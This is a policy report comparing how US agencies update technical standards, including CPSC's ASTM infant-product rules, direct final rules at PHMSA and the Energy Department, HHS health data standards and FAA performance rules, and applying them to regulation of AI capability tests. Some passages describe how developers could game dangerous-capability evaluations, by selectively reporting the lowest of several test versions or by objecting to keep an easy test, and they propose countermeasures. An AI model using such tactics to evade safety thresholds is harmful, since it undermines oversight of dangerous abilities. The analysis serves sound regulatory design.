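The Commission replies that the committees also include testing laboratories, consumer advocates and regulators. Its own staff worked with ASTM on the 2025 bassinet edition, which the industry's trade association supported, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *CPSC finalizes 2025 bassinets and cradles safety standard* (2025). That edition has stricter limits on tilted sleep surfaces and requires a bassinet either to stand at least 16 inches high or to pass load tests on its sides and base, so a low bassinet without legs can apparently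 qualify. It's impossible to know whether the fired commissioners would have accepted this. Consumer groups also support some revisions, and two urged the Commission to accept the 2023 toy edition, according to CPSC (2024).

The public plays little part in the federal stage. The Commission now asks for comments after each notice from ASTM, but it received only two on the 2023 toy edition, four on the 2025 bassinet edition and six on the 2026 toddler bed edition. The 2025 crib edition drew eight, seven of them from students doing a class assignment. One commenter on the bassinet edition found an error in the electrical requirements. The Commission agreed, but accepted the edition anyway and said ASTM could correct the error in a later edition.

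Perhaps few people object to a crib standard, and those who do can raise their objections with ASTM's committee before the text is final. But people also have little reason to comment, because the Commission has said in the rules that update its regulations that comments would not change the standard.

### Can a private body's revision become law?

In *Carter Coal* (1936), a case on wages in the coal industry, the Supreme Court refused to let a group of companies make rules for their competitors. A manufacturer bound by a new ASTM edition could make a similar argument. The New Civil Liberties Alliance helped challenge a 2019 update to the standard for infant bath seats (NCLA, *Petitioners Appendix Vol. 2 Milice v. CPSC*, 2020), but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because it was filed too late.

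The Supreme Court returned to private delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, schools and poor households. A private nonprofit estimates the cost of the subsidies, and the FCC uses those estimates to set the charge. The Court upheld the arrangement 6 to 3. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that a private body may assist an agency that keeps the power to decide, and found that the nonprofit was only an adviser. Under the FCC's rules, the estimates count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days, so default approval alone evidently doesn't make such an arrangement unconstitutional.

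The CPSC's position is similar in some ways. It chose the original standard, has 90 days to review each revision, and can reject one that fails the safety test. It can also start an ordinary rulemaking later, as it did for bassinets.

However, ASTM writes the requirements, while the FCC's nonprofit only supplies estimates under rules that the FCC wrote. The CPSC also can't edit an infant standard during its review. It says it can skip notice and comment because the edition takes effect by law whatever the Commission does, which makes ASTM look more like the lawmaker. The best answer to this objection is the Commission's 90-day veto, and the statute would be harder to defend if the Commission could not use it. *Consumers' Research* probably helps the CPSC overall, but it doesn't settle whether the statute is constitutional.

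### The same clock for AI tests

A default would help an AI regulator most by easing its burden of proof. OSHA has to show that a significant risk remains before it tightens a limit. Under its statute, the CPSC needs a reason only when it rejects a revision. An AI regulator with the same statute could accept a new set of test problems simply because the answers to the old ones had leaked.

At METR's latest doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about threefold in 180 days, compared with twelve- or thirteenfold in the time the median major rule takes. That is a large improvement, but 180 days can still be too long. Suppose a standards body had adopted SWE-bench Pro and notified a regulator on February 23, 2026, when OpenAI recommended the test. The regulator could have objected until May 24. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, but the test would still have become mandatory on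 August 22, with about 30% of its tasks broken.

Under the infant-product clause, the regulator could at least have postponed the effective date. An AI statute could go further and let the regulator reject a test at any time before it takes effect, or suspend it afterward. It could also let the regulator start the 180-day period itself when a new edition comes out. Otherwise a standards body whose members include AI developers could keep an easy test in force by not sending a notice, much as the bassinet rule stayed unchanged until 2022 because ASTM had not sent one.

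## Direct final rules at the Energy Department and the pipeline regulator in 2025

A revised crib standard becomes law unless the CPSC rejects it. A direct final rule also takes effect by default, but any member of the public can stop it by raising a serious objection. Agencies don't need special permission from Congress to use this procedure, so it may be the quickest way for a regulator to amend an existing AI testing rule. In 2025 the Energy Department and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates the safety of oil and gas pipelines, each published a batch of direct final rules. Updates to technical standards went through easily, while most of the contested changes stalled.

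### From publication to effect

PHMSA's procedure, in 49 CFR 190.339, is fairly typical:

1. The agency publishes the full text as a final rule, with its reasons, a deadline for comments and an effective date. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025), a rule on patrolling pipelines with drones and satellites, came out on July 1, with comments due by September 2 and an effective date of October 9.
2. The agency reads the comments and decides whether any of them is adverse.
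3. If none is, the agency publishes a confirmation. The rule takes effect on the date first announced or 30 days after the confirmation, whichever is later, as PHMSA explained when it moved one rule from October 9 to November 3.
4. If a comment is adverse, the agency withdraws the rule before it takes effect. PHMSA may then revise the text and issue another direct final rule, or publish an ordinary proposal.

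Many agencies, including the EPA and the NRC, publish an identical proposal on the same day as a direct final rule. If someone objects, they withdraw the final rule, treat the comments as comments on the proposal, and continue with ordinary rulemaking. The contents list of the Federal Register (2025) for July 1 shows no companion proposals for PHMSA's direct final rules, so the agency had to begin the rulemaking again after each withdrawal.

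The procedure saves time because the agency drafts and clears one document instead of two. The EPA developed it for rules it expected nobody to comment on, including technical changes to test methods that a professional association had already adopted.

### When comments are "unnecessary"

Section 553 lets an agency skip the proposal and the comments if it finds good cause, meaning that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Direct final rules rely on the "unnecessary" ground. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. appeals court limited that ground to routine rules that are insignificant in their effect and inconsequential to the industry and the public. An agency that issues a direct final rule predicts that nobody has a serious objection, and the comment period tests that prediction.

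The Administrative Conference (ACUS) endorsed the procedure in Recommendation 95-4, which it adopted shortly before closing in 1995 (it reopened in 2010). The recommendation told agencies to use direct final rules whenever comments are unnecessary, unless doing so would not save time, according to a draft of ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption*. Jeffrey Lubbers, a special counsel to ACUS, commented on an October 2024 ACUS draft that agencies do not routinely use direct final rules in such cases, "nor do we want them to do so every time." For example, an agency can lawfully correct a misspelled chemical name without inviting comments.

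Whether a direct final rule takes effect depends largely on what counts as an objection. ACUS defined a significant adverse comment as one that explains why the rule would be inappropriate, or why it would be ineffective or unacceptable without a change. This includes challenges to the rule's basic premise but not mere dislike of the rule. PHMSA's predecessor cited the definition in the Federal Register (1996) when it adopted direct final rulemaking.

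In 2025 the Energy Department set a higher bar for adverse comments. Under its May 16 notice on financial assistance rules, they had to raise a serious issue about "each of the independent grounds for the rule." If the department gave three reasons for a repeal, comments that refuted only two would not have stopped it. Under this standard, an agency can make a direct final rule harder to stop by giving more reasons for it.

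### Interim final rules and emergencies

An interim final rule also starts without a proposal, but it takes effect before the agency has considered any comments, and an objection does not suspend it. Agencies usually justify one by arguing that waiting would be impracticable, as with an urgent defect in an aircraft, or would harm the public. The second reason covers cases in which announcing a rule in advance would itself do damage, as when sellers could raise their prices before planned price controls begin.

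In *Mack Trucks*, the EPA had issued an interim final rule that let makers of truck engines pay a penalty and keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit. The rule mainly helped one company, Navistar. Its competitors, which had spent money to meet the limit, sued. The court struck down the rule because the competitors plainly had comments to make on it and Navistar's difficulties were not an emergency.

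ACUS has recommended since 1983 that agencies take comments after issuing a rule under the good-cause exception. These comments can improve the text, but the agency has less reason to hurry once its rule is in force, and an "interim" rule can last for years.

### Pipelines: 16 standards and four other changes

PHMSA published 20 direct final rules on pipelines on July 1, 2025. Sixteen would replace old editions of industry standards with newer ones, and the other four would change reporting, patrol and filing requirements. The agency announced the outcomes on October 2 and lists them in its *Notices and Rulemaking Documents*. Industrial Training Services' *PHMSA Updates 20 Regulatory Notices* (2025) lists 16 rules as confirmed to take effect on January 1, 2026, one as confirmed with a later date, and three as withdrawn.

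The 16 confirmed rules were the 16 standards updates. Some were long overdue. PHMSA replaced a 2009 standard for plastic pipe fittings with the 2023 edition, a 2012 report on the strength of plastic pipe with the 2024 edition, and the 2017 National Electrical Code with the 2023 code. The agency received no comment that it thought serious enough to stop any of these updates.

Of the four other rules, the only survivor clarified what happens when a filing deadline falls on a weekend or holiday. The three withdrawn rules received 14 comments between them:

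- **Annual reports:** PHMSA wanted to move the deadline for gas pipeline operators from March 15 to June 15. Two of three commenters supported the change. The third, the Environmental Defense Fund, argued that later reports would reduce the value of the safety data, according to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026).
- **Patrols:** The drone and satellite rule drew seven comments. The Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, opposed it mainly on procedural grounds and asked for more explanation and a chance to comment on the new wording, as PHMSA recounts.
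- **Property damage:** Operators must report accidents above a certain cost. PHMSA wanted to leave out some indirect costs of reaching a pipeline to repair it, and PHMSA received four comments, some of them adverse.

PHMSA proposed all three rules again on April 24, 2026, 297 days after it first published them, this time through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. Comments stayed open until June 23. If PHMSA had published companion proposals alongside the direct final rules, it could have begun answering the objections in September 2025.

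PHMSA also updated standards by ordinary rulemaking in the same period, which allows a rough comparison. *Pipeline Safety: Periodic Standards Update II* (2025) adopted 19 newer editions and took effect on January 10, 2026, 1,230 days after the agency proposed them on August 29, 2022. The direct final updates took 184 days and could have taken effect sooner, but PHMSA chose January 1 as the effective date. Industry members of its advisory committees had asked for dates that left operators time to change their training. The filing-deadline rule took effect after 125 days, close to the 122 days the NRC took for its code cases.

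The process took 1,230 days despite little opposition. The proposal drew nine comments, most of them supportive, and one advisory committee endorsed it unanimously. The other had two dissenters, who objected only that one publisher's standards were not free to read online. PHMSA didn't take the proposal to the committees until January 2025, almost two and a half years after publishing it. The agency probably could have adopted most of these editions by direct final rule.

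A faster procedure only helps if someone at the agency decides that an update is worth starting. PHMSA's predecessor adopted direct final rules in 1996, but PHMSA left the 2009 fittings standard in place until 2026, apparently because for years nobody made that decision.

That may be changing. According to *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings* (Hainline, Olenchuk and Kim, 2026), PHMSA issued 15 more direct final rules on standards in April 2026. They were to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless someone objected by June 23. Three of them covered standards that the agency had just updated in the first batch, including a specification for gas pipe fittings. The 2021 edition of that specification became binding more than four years after it was published, while the May 2025 edition would become binding after 20 months. The Senate has also passed a pipeline bill, the *PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025*,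 with a section titled "Timely incorporation by reference".

### The Energy Department: old paperwork and civil rights

The Energy Department published its batch of direct final rules on May 16, 2025, and accepted comments for 31 days. Its later notices show what happened to eight of the rules, which fall into two groups of four.

Four of the Energy Department's direct final rules dealt with old or internal procedures. They covered the department's hearings office, a 1974 law on collecting energy information, outdated financial assistance rules, and the transfer of cases from predecessor agencies in 1977. The department received comments on all four, published its answers on July 14, and moved the effective date to August 13.

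The other four would have repealed civil rights requirements for programs that receive the department's money, including a rule on nondiscrimination in new construction. The four rules drew tens of thousands of negative comments, according to E&E News' *DOE punts civil rights rules after public outcry*. The department acknowledged that some of the comments were significant and adverse. It had said it would withdraw the rules in that case, but instead postponed them to September 12.

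The Energy Department then postponed the repeals again, moving the repeal of its rules on education programs to November 9 and two others to December 9. In December it delayed the repeal of its general nondiscrimination rules by another 90 days and moved the repeal of its rules on loans to minority businesses to March 9, 2026, nearly ten months after publication.

| Direct final rules | Number | Result |
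|---|---|---|
| PHMSA standards updates | 16 | Confirmed for January 1, 2026 |
| PHMSA filing-deadline rule | 1 | Confirmed for November 3, 2025 |
| PHMSA reporting and patrol changes | 3 | Withdrawn October 2, 2025 |
| Energy Department procedures | 4 | Comments answered, moved to August 13, 2025 |
| Energy Department civil rights repeals | 4 | Postponed repeatedly |

The repeated postponements put the department in an awkward legal position, because it can hardly claim that comments were unnecessary after receiving tens of thousands and considering some of them serious. It could better defend the rules by arguing that the notices served as a proposal, since they gave the public the full text and a chance to respond. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules that followed interim rules with a request for comments, even though the agencies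 had never published a document labeled a proposal. The Energy Department could make the same argument if it answered the objections and issued new final rules. Opponents could reply that 31 days was too little time to respond and that the department had presented its decision as already made.

In the meantime the old requirements stay in force, but a university or company funded by the department can't tell how long they will last. An AI developer would face the same uncertainty if a regulator kept postponing the replacement of a test, and might have to prepare for both the old test and the new one.

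The contrast between the standards and the repeals doesn't show that technical changes are never controversial, because PHMSA chose which standards to include in its July batch. It left out the newest edition of a welding standard, which industry groups had criticized during the ordinary rulemaking. The remaining updates had already been through private committees where manufacturers, operators and PHMSA staff could raise objections, while no such committee had considered the civil rights repeals.

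### Why one objection can be enough

In ordinary rulemaking, if a company submits evidence that a new test method doesn't work, the agency can explain why it disagrees and go ahead. Dresser, which makes pipe fittings, asked PHMSA to delay adopting a 2020 standard until ASTM had dealt with problems in its testing protocols. PHMSA answered in one sentence that operators could manage "without great difficulty", and adopted the standard.

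The same comment might well have stopped a direct final rule. The agency's legal reason for skipping the proposal is that it expects no serious objections. Once Dresser raises one, that reason no longer holds, even if 50 other companies support the rule and the agency thinks Dresser is wrong. An agency that went ahead anyway would risk losing the whole rule in court, so withdrawing it is usually safer.

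Stopping a rule over one objection protects people whom the agency has overlooked, and sometimes it improves the text. After the Pipeline Safety Trust objected to the patrol rule, PHMSA analyzed the rule's costs and kept the existing requirement that patrol methods be "appropriate" rather than "suitable". It also required drone and satellite images to be current. Other commenters had pointed out that satellites don't "traverse" a pipeline's route, and PHMSA changed that word to "observe".

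But it also lets one party cause months of delay. The Environmental Defense Fund's comment on annual reports didn't persuade PHMSA, which proposed the same deadline again and estimated the deadline would save operators about $1 million a year. A developer whose model does well on an old AI test could submit one carefully argued comment for far less than it would cost to prepare for a harder test.

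Agencies can limit the effect of an objection by publishing each change as a separate rule. PHMSA issued its 16 standards updates this way, so an objection to the electrical code update would not have delayed the one for pipe fittings. OSHA had covered 428 substances in a single 1989 rule, and a court struck down all of its new exposure limits.

Congress can also limit the effect of objections to a direct final rule. Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(p)(4), the Energy Department can issue a special kind of direct final rule for appliance efficiency when manufacturers, states and efficiency advocates jointly recommend a standard. It must publish an identical proposal at the same time, and it withdraws the rule only if it decides that the objections may provide a reasonable basis for doing so. A similar law for AI could let developers, independent evaluators and safety groups jointly recommend a new test.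 A single objector could still comment, but could not block the test just by raising an issue that deserved an answer. However, the three groups would have to agree first, which may take longer than the comment period.

### Repeals without comment

In a memorandum of April 9, 2025, President Trump told agencies to identify regulations that conflict with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to repeal the clearly unlawful ones without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allows it. Unlike with a direct final rule, opponents can stop such a repeal only in court.

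The argument for the memorandum is that comments cannot make an unlawful rule lawful. If a Supreme Court decision settles the matter, a year of comments only prolongs enforcement of an unlawful rule. OSHA reasoned similarly in 1993, when it restored its old exposure limits without taking comments because a court had struck down the new ones.

OSHA, however, was carrying out a decision about its own rule. The 2025 memorandum asks agencies to apply decisions that were mostly about other rules, and lawyers often disagree about how broadly a precedent applies. In *Consumer Energy Council v. FERC* (1982), the energy regulator argued that it could repeal a rule without comment because the rule was defective. The D.C. appeals court answered that the public should be able to comment on whether a rule is defective. Otherwise, an agency under new leadership could repeal almost any rule without comment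 by declaring it illegal.

The critics seem to be right, except where a court has already ruled on the regulation or a nearly identical one. An AI testing rule would be an easy target for such a repeal if it relied on an old statute that never mentioned AI. A clear grant of authority from Congress would protect the rule much better than any procedural safeguard the agency could write.

### Three changes to an AI testing rule

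Suppose a regulator's rule cites a particular test and its scoring code, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above a threshold for dangerous abilities. The regulator wants to fix the code, replace the test and add a new danger to those the rule covers.

Correcting the scoring code could plausibly go through as a direct final rule. Few people would defend a check like the one in SWE-bench Verified that required a function name the task didn't mention. But the correction could raise a model's score above the threshold, and its developer would then have a good reason to object. Before publishing the rule, the regulator could rescore earlier results and report how many models would cross the threshold. If none would, it could reasonably call the correction routine. If several would, it should probably use the ordinary process from the start, or at least publish a companion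 proposal.

If the correction took 125 days, PHMSA's fastest pace, AI time horizons would slightly more than double in the meantime, based on METR's latest doubling time. Developers would use a faulty score for about four months, which is tolerable for a small error but not for one that hides a dangerous ability.

Replacing a saturated benchmark would usually not qualify for a direct final rule. Everyone may agree that the old test is too easy but disagree about the new one, including its difficulty, its cost and the score that should count as dangerous. These choices matter a great deal to developers, so the change would have trouble meeting the standard in *Mack Trucks* even if nobody commented. If a commenter showed that some of the new tasks were broken, the regulator would be right to withdraw the rule.

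The comment period might also be too short to find such faults. If a regulator had adopted SWE-bench Pro by direct final rule on the day OpenAI recommended it, and allowed 63 days for comment, as PHMSA did, the comment period would have closed more than ten weeks before OpenAI reported the broken tasks.

Some replacements would be easier. A standards body with developers and independent evaluators among its members might issue a new edition that keeps the test's design and scoring but replaces problems whose answers have leaked. That is much closer to a new edition of a pipe standard, and a direct final rule could work if the body had shown that scores on the two editions mean the same thing. The regulator could also use a direct final rule to add the new test as an optional alternative, and use the ordinary process to retire the old one. Few developers would object to the option, but most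 would not choose a harder test until they had to.

Adding a new danger should go through ordinary notice and comment because it creates a new duty, and the public may have useful evidence about whether the danger is real and whether anyone can test for it reliably. Civil liberties groups and AI researchers might object as strongly as developers if the test required people to handle dangerous information.

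An interim final rule might be justified if the danger were urgent, for example if evaluators found that models already on sale could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The regulator would need to explain why it couldn't wait for comments. It would also need to act soon after learning of the problem, since months of inaction would weaken its claim of an emergency. A general argument that AI changes quickly would probably fail, because it would apply to every amendment the regulator made.

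## Health data standards: two ways of updating inside one department

A regulator can keep an old standard in force and let companies use a newer one if they want to. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does this for the software that doctors and hospitals use to keep health records, and developers of that software can sometimes use a new version of a standard within three months of its publication. For electronic insurance claims, HHS requires everyone to use the same version of a standard and needs a new rule to change it. The version in force in 2026 dates from 2003.

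### Insurance claims: one new version in 26 years

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required HHS to set standards for the electronic messages that health care providers and insurers exchange about bills, payments and coverage. Most of these standards come from X12, a private standards body. The standards fix the layout of each message so that an insurer's computer can read a claim from any hospital. They bind insurers, the providers that send such messages, and clearinghouses, which relay messages and translate them where necessary.

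HHS adopted X12's version 4010 in August 2000 and has replaced it only once, with version 5010. That update had three stages:

- **Standards body:** X12 put version 5010 to a vote in 2003.
- **Department:** HHS published its final rule on January 16, 2009, about six years later. This stage includes any time X12 took to ask for the update.
- **Changeover:** Companies had until January 1, 2012, almost three years, to switch.

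The law allows much faster updates. HHS may change a standard every 12 months and give companies as little as 180 days to comply, according to its *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026). X12 publishes improved standards every year. In a presentation to the department's advisers, X12 (2023) complained that federal rulemaking takes a very long time and follows no predictable schedule.

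HHS took even longer to set standards for claims attachments, the medical notes and test results that support a claim, which offices still often send by fax or mail. It proposed standards in September 2005 but dropped them after commenters persuaded it that the technology was immature. Congress later set a deadline of January 1, 2014. HHS proposed new standards in December 2022 and published the final rule 1,189 days later, on March 24, 2026, more than 12 years after the deadline. Companies have until May 2028 to comply. HHS expects the rule to save about $304 million a year on net, so the delay was expensive if that estimate is roughly right.

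The attachments rule also shows how an agency can update a standard during a rulemaking. HHS proposed the 2017 edition of one technical guide but adopted the 2022 edition. It did not need a new proposal because it classified the changes as "maintenance", which refines a guide's content without adding to it.

### Why version 5010 is still mandatory

In June 2022 X12 asked HHS to move claims and payment notices to version 8020. HIPAA requires HHS to rely on the recommendations of an advisory committee, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS). The committee took written comments, held a hearing, and advised against the update 372 days after X12's request.

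NCVHS (2023) accepted that version 5010 was obsolete but objected to moving only some types of message to version 8020, because nobody had shown that the two versions would work together. Version 8020 also couldn't handle expected changes to the codes for diagnoses and drugs. The committee also objected that it had too little evidence on costs and benefits.

That last objection is hard to answer. Some organizations told the committee they would have no figures until HHS published a proposed rule, but the committee wanted figures before it would recommend one.

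In December 2025, X12 (2025) recommended moving every mandatory message to version 8060 at once, which would reduce the problem of mixed versions. At a listening session on July 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that handles these standards, asked whether software vendors would be ready in about three years. Tennant (2026) presented the views of WEDI, an association of insurers, providers and software companies, in *CMS Listening Session*. Many members favored moving all the messages together but found it hard to estimate the return on investment before seeing a proposed rule.

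HHS has not yet proposed a rule to replace version 5010. If the industry switches in mid-2029, that version will have been mandatory for about 17 and a half years. The delay since 2022 has come from advisory reviews, requests for cost data and X12's work on a better version, not from public comment on a proposed rule. Even after a final rule, thousands of organizations would have to change their systems and test them with one another.

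### Record software: approval without a new rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), also part of HHS, runs a certification program for health record software. The program has included disclosure requirements for AI. Developers join voluntarily, though Medicare gives hospitals a financial reason to use certified products. To get a product certified, a developer must show that the product follows the standards in ONC's regulations.

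A 2020 rule created the Standards Version Advancement Process, which lets developers use newer versions of many of those standards. It runs once a year:

1. ONC asks the public which newer versions are ready. In 2026 it took comments on any standard in the eligible parts of the program, according to ONC's *Standards Version Advancement Process*.
2. The National Coordinator, who heads the office, approves some of them, and ONC publishes the list in June.
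3. Developers may start using the approved versions 60 days later.
4. A developer updating a certified product tells its customers and its certification body in advance, including whether it will keep supporting the old version. It then has to show that the product fully conforms to the new one.

ONC released the 2026 list on June 30, and developers could use the versions on it from August 29. ONC's *2026 Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP) Fact Sheet* (2026) lists eight newer versions. One is US Core 9.0.0, a guide to how apps request patient data from record systems, which came out in June 2026, so developers could use it within three months. Another, a list of the patient data that systems should be able to exchange, came out in July 2025, so developers had to wait 13 months to use it. Because ONC's cycle is annual, developers wait much longer for a standard that comes out just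 after a release than for one that comes out just before.

Before the 2026 approvals, ONC's *Standards Version Advancement Process (SVAP)* listed 16 newer versions of standards that developers could use. That list left out versions that later approvals had replaced, so ONC has approved more than 24 in total.

ONC can approve versions this way because developers don't have to adopt them. The regulation still cites a fixed version, and a developer who keeps using it stays in compliance. ONC keeps its list of approved versions outside the regulation, unlike the NRC with its code cases. The regulators of small aircraft and drinking water can also accept new methods outside their rules.

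### Raising the minimum

The version in ONC's regulations remains the minimum, and ONC needs ordinary rulemaking to raise it. One recent rule replaced version 3.1.1 of US Core with version 6.1.0, which had come out in June 2023. Developers originally had until December 31, 2025, to update their products, but ONC effectively extended the deadline to March 1, 2026, after a government shutdown, according to ASTP/ONC's *ONC Certification Criteria for Health IT by Regulatory Update Deadline* (ASTP/ONC was the office's name at the time). Developers could therefore wait 32 months after version 6.1.0 came out to adopt it and still comply with the rule.

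Some of the minimum versions are much older. ONC's regulations cite CMS's 2020 guide for reports on the quality of hospital care, although CMS has issued newer guides and ONC has approved the 2026 one as an option. Optional updates may make it easier to leave an old minimum in place, because the companies that most want a newer version can use it without pressing for a new rule.

### The deregulatory rule of 2026

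Developers can use newer versions of the standards only in the parts of the certification program that require real-world testing, in which they check how certified products perform in actual use. On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed large cuts to the program. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* described plans to reduce the testing requirements and to take "deregulatory actions" on the version process itself. In June 2025, the office had already stopped requiring developers to report most of their test results.

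The final rule came out 303 days after the proposal, on October 28, 2026. It removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC kept most of its original aims but did not adopt the full overhaul it had proposed (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) has separate sections on real-world testing and on certification to newer versions, so the duties ONC described in its summer fact sheet may change when most of the rule takes effect on December 27. Where ONC removes a criterion, newer versions it had approved only for that criterion will no longer matter for certification.

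### How much faster is the optional route?

The approvals show how quickly ONC allows new versions, but not how many products use them. ONC's fact sheet and web page on the process don't include the number of developers who have taken part. Someone could work this out from ONC's public list of certified products, which records the newer versions each product is certified to. *Recommendations to Modernize Adoption of HIPAA Transaction Standards* (2022), a letter from the advisory committee NCVHS, calls the process a "success story" and a possible model for HIPAA, but cites no figures on use.

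Comparing ONC's optional versions with HIPAA's mandatory ones would also be unfair. Among mandatory versions, ONC's US Core 6.1.0 took 32 months from publication to its final deadline, while HIPAA's version 5010 took eight years or more from X12's vote. ONC is still much faster, so the optional route can't explain the whole difference. The advisory committee and the industry's demand for a long changeover probably explain much of the rest.

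Insurance claims are also harder to update one company at a time, because a claim is useless unless the recipient can read it. NCVHS argued in 2022 that some updates could be optional. A cardiology practice that implants pacemakers might need a version with a field for the device's identification number, while a dermatology practice could stay on the old version and pay nothing. Less than a year later, the committee rejected version 8020, partly because it would mix versions. The two positions are compatible, since in 2022 the committee wanted HHS to allow several versions only once they had proved workable, but they show how hard it is to apply the general idea to a particular update.

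Hospital and doctors' groups also worried that large insurers could use their market power to push providers into accepting supposedly optional standards.

HHS may soon have to combine its two approaches. In April 2026 it proposed replacing the X12 message for prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment in advance, with a newer standard that ONC also uses. ONC's regulations cite version 2.0.1 of this standard, and its 2026 list allows version 2.2.1. ONC's *Advancements in Health IT* (2026) describes the newer version as more reliable and better suited to automation. If the final HIPAA rule cites one fixed version and has no similar option for newer ones, record software could adopt versions that insurers cannot lawfully use.

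### The cost of several versions at once

WEDI's members described what would happen if insurers and providers used versions 5010 and 8060 side by side. A hospital might send a 5010 claim and get back an 8060 payment notice, or a patient's two insurers might use different versions. Companies would need software to translate in both directions and would have to track which version each partner used. Translation can't supply information that the older message never contained, so analysts would have incomplete data.

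X12 has pilot-tested mixed versions and found no harmful effects, according to Tennant. Some members still wanted CMS to support full-scale trials. They expected most of the cost to come from testing with partners, retraining staff and running two systems at once, rather than from converting the message formats.

ONC nevertheless now allows more versions at once. Until 2026, approving a newer version generally ended the approval of the previous one for new users. Now earlier versions stay available unless ONC withdraws them. A developer can use US Core 6.1.0, the required minimum, or version 7.0.0, 8.0.0 or 9.0.0. Developers don't have to adopt a new version every year, but an app that connects to many record systems may have to work with all four. ONC also has to maintain tools for checking products against each version. It promised the tools for the 2026 list by December 31, four months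 after developers could start using the new versions.

### When an AI test has several versions

Mixed versions would be easier to manage for AI tests than for claims in one respect, because an AI developer can run a new version without waiting for anyone else to upgrade, while a hospital can't switch to a new claims format by itself. Early users could also supply the evidence on cost and reliability that HHS has had trouble getting for claims.

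Comparing the results would be harder. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60% of the problems in a hacking test, and four equally difficult versions of the test are in use, each with 200 different problems. A model that solves 63% of such problems on average has about a 17% chance of scoring below 60% on any one version, just by luck. If its developer can run all four and report only the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the safeguards is about 53%:

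1 − (1 − 0.17)^4 ≈ 0.53

This assumes that luck on one version is independent of luck on the others. If one version is also easier to do badly on, the developer's advantage is larger.

The regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to name the version before they run the test and to report every run. ONC already requires developers to give notice before they update a certified product, though for a different reason. An AI regulator would also need to fix the number of attempts and the tools and computing power a model may use. Otherwise two scores on the same version could differ because of the setup.

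The regulator would then need to know which score on the new version corresponds to 60% on the old one. Testing bodies could run the same group of models on both versions and find the new score that best separates the models above the old threshold from those below it. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions from year to year to adjust for a harder exam. Repeating questions is riskier in AI tests because the answers can leak. Testing bodies would have to keep the repeated questions secret, and should compare the versions using models that had not seen the old answers.

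Even with careful work, the choice of tasks can change the result, as it did when METR estimated doubling times with its older and newer task suites. If the new version tests a different ability, such as breaking into a whole network instead of finding a single software flaw, scores can't be reliably converted between versions. The regulator would then have to set a new threshold, which would normally require notice and comment.

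An evaluator can rerun an old model on a new test if the developer has kept the model. A rule could require developers to keep models for a few years. That would be much easier than recovering information that a hospital never put in its claims.

None of this would make developers choose a harder test. Expiry dates might, and ONC's regulations already set them for some old versions. An AI rule could set an expiry date for each version of a test when the agency first adopts it, and require developers to switch to a version from an approved list by that date. The old version would then lapse without a new rule. But the approved versions would no longer be purely optional, so the agency would need clear authority from Congress to add to the list without notice and comment. It would also need to have a replacement ready before the old version expired, or extend the old version if there was none.

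## Small aircraft and drinking water: accepting new test methods outside the rule

ONC's regulations name a minimum version of each standard, so ONC has to issue a new rule to raise the minimum. A regulator can avoid this by leaving the method out of the rule. Since 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for small airplanes. Its rules describe the result a design must achieve, and the agency decides separately which methods manufacturers can use to show it. The EPA still names laboratory methods in its drinking water rules, but it can add alternatives by publishing a notice. Both agencies can approve a new method without notice and comment, but they still have to decide whether it is good enough, and that decision would be much harder for AI.

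### From an ellipse to "rapid and safe evacuation"

Part 23 of the aviation regulations covers airplanes that seat up to 19 passengers and weigh up to 19,000 pounds at takeoff. The FAA has to approve a design before a manufacturer can produce it for use in the United States.

The old Part 23 prescribed many design details. An emergency exit had to be "large enough to admit a 19-by-26-inch ellipse", according to the FAA's *Emergency exits* (2014). The current requirement, in the eCFR's *Occupant System Design Protection*, is that an airplane's design must allow "rapid and safe evacuation" in the conditions likely after an emergency landing. An applicant can meet this performance-based rule with exits of any shape that allow such an evacuation.

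The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains why the agency made the change. The old rules sorted airplanes by weight and engine type because light airplanes had once been simple and slow. When manufacturers began building fast, complex light airplanes, the FAA added stricter requirements, often based on those for large transport airplanes. Some of the stricter requirements also applied to simple airplanes.

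The old rules also assumed piston or turbine engines, so an electric airplane didn't fit them. A manufacturer with an unusual design often needed a special condition, an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety, all of which took time. An advisory committee reported that the industry believed it could limit the risk of delay only by avoiding new designs and test methods. The detailed rules were therefore holding back equipment that could have made airplanes safer.

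The FAA and industry began studying the problem in 2008. In November 2013 Congress passed the *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013*, which required a final rule by December 15, 2015. The FAA did not propose a rule until March 7, 2016. It published the final rule on December 30, 2016, 381 days after the deadline, and delayed the effective date by eight months to allow time for training its engineers and the industry's.

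The FAA went from proposal to final rule in only 298 days, even though it rewrote almost all of Part 23 and received 692 comments. Most commenters supported the change. As with the NRC's boiler codes, most of the time passed before the proposal. A performance-based rule can evidently take as long to write as any other, so any time savings have to come later, when methods can change without a change to the rule.

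### How the FAA accepts a method

Under section 23.2010, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accepted means of compliance*, applicants must show that they meet Part 23 by a method that the FAA has accepted, called a means of compliance. They have three options:

- **A consensus standard:** They can follow ASTM standards that the FAA has accepted, with any changes it requires.
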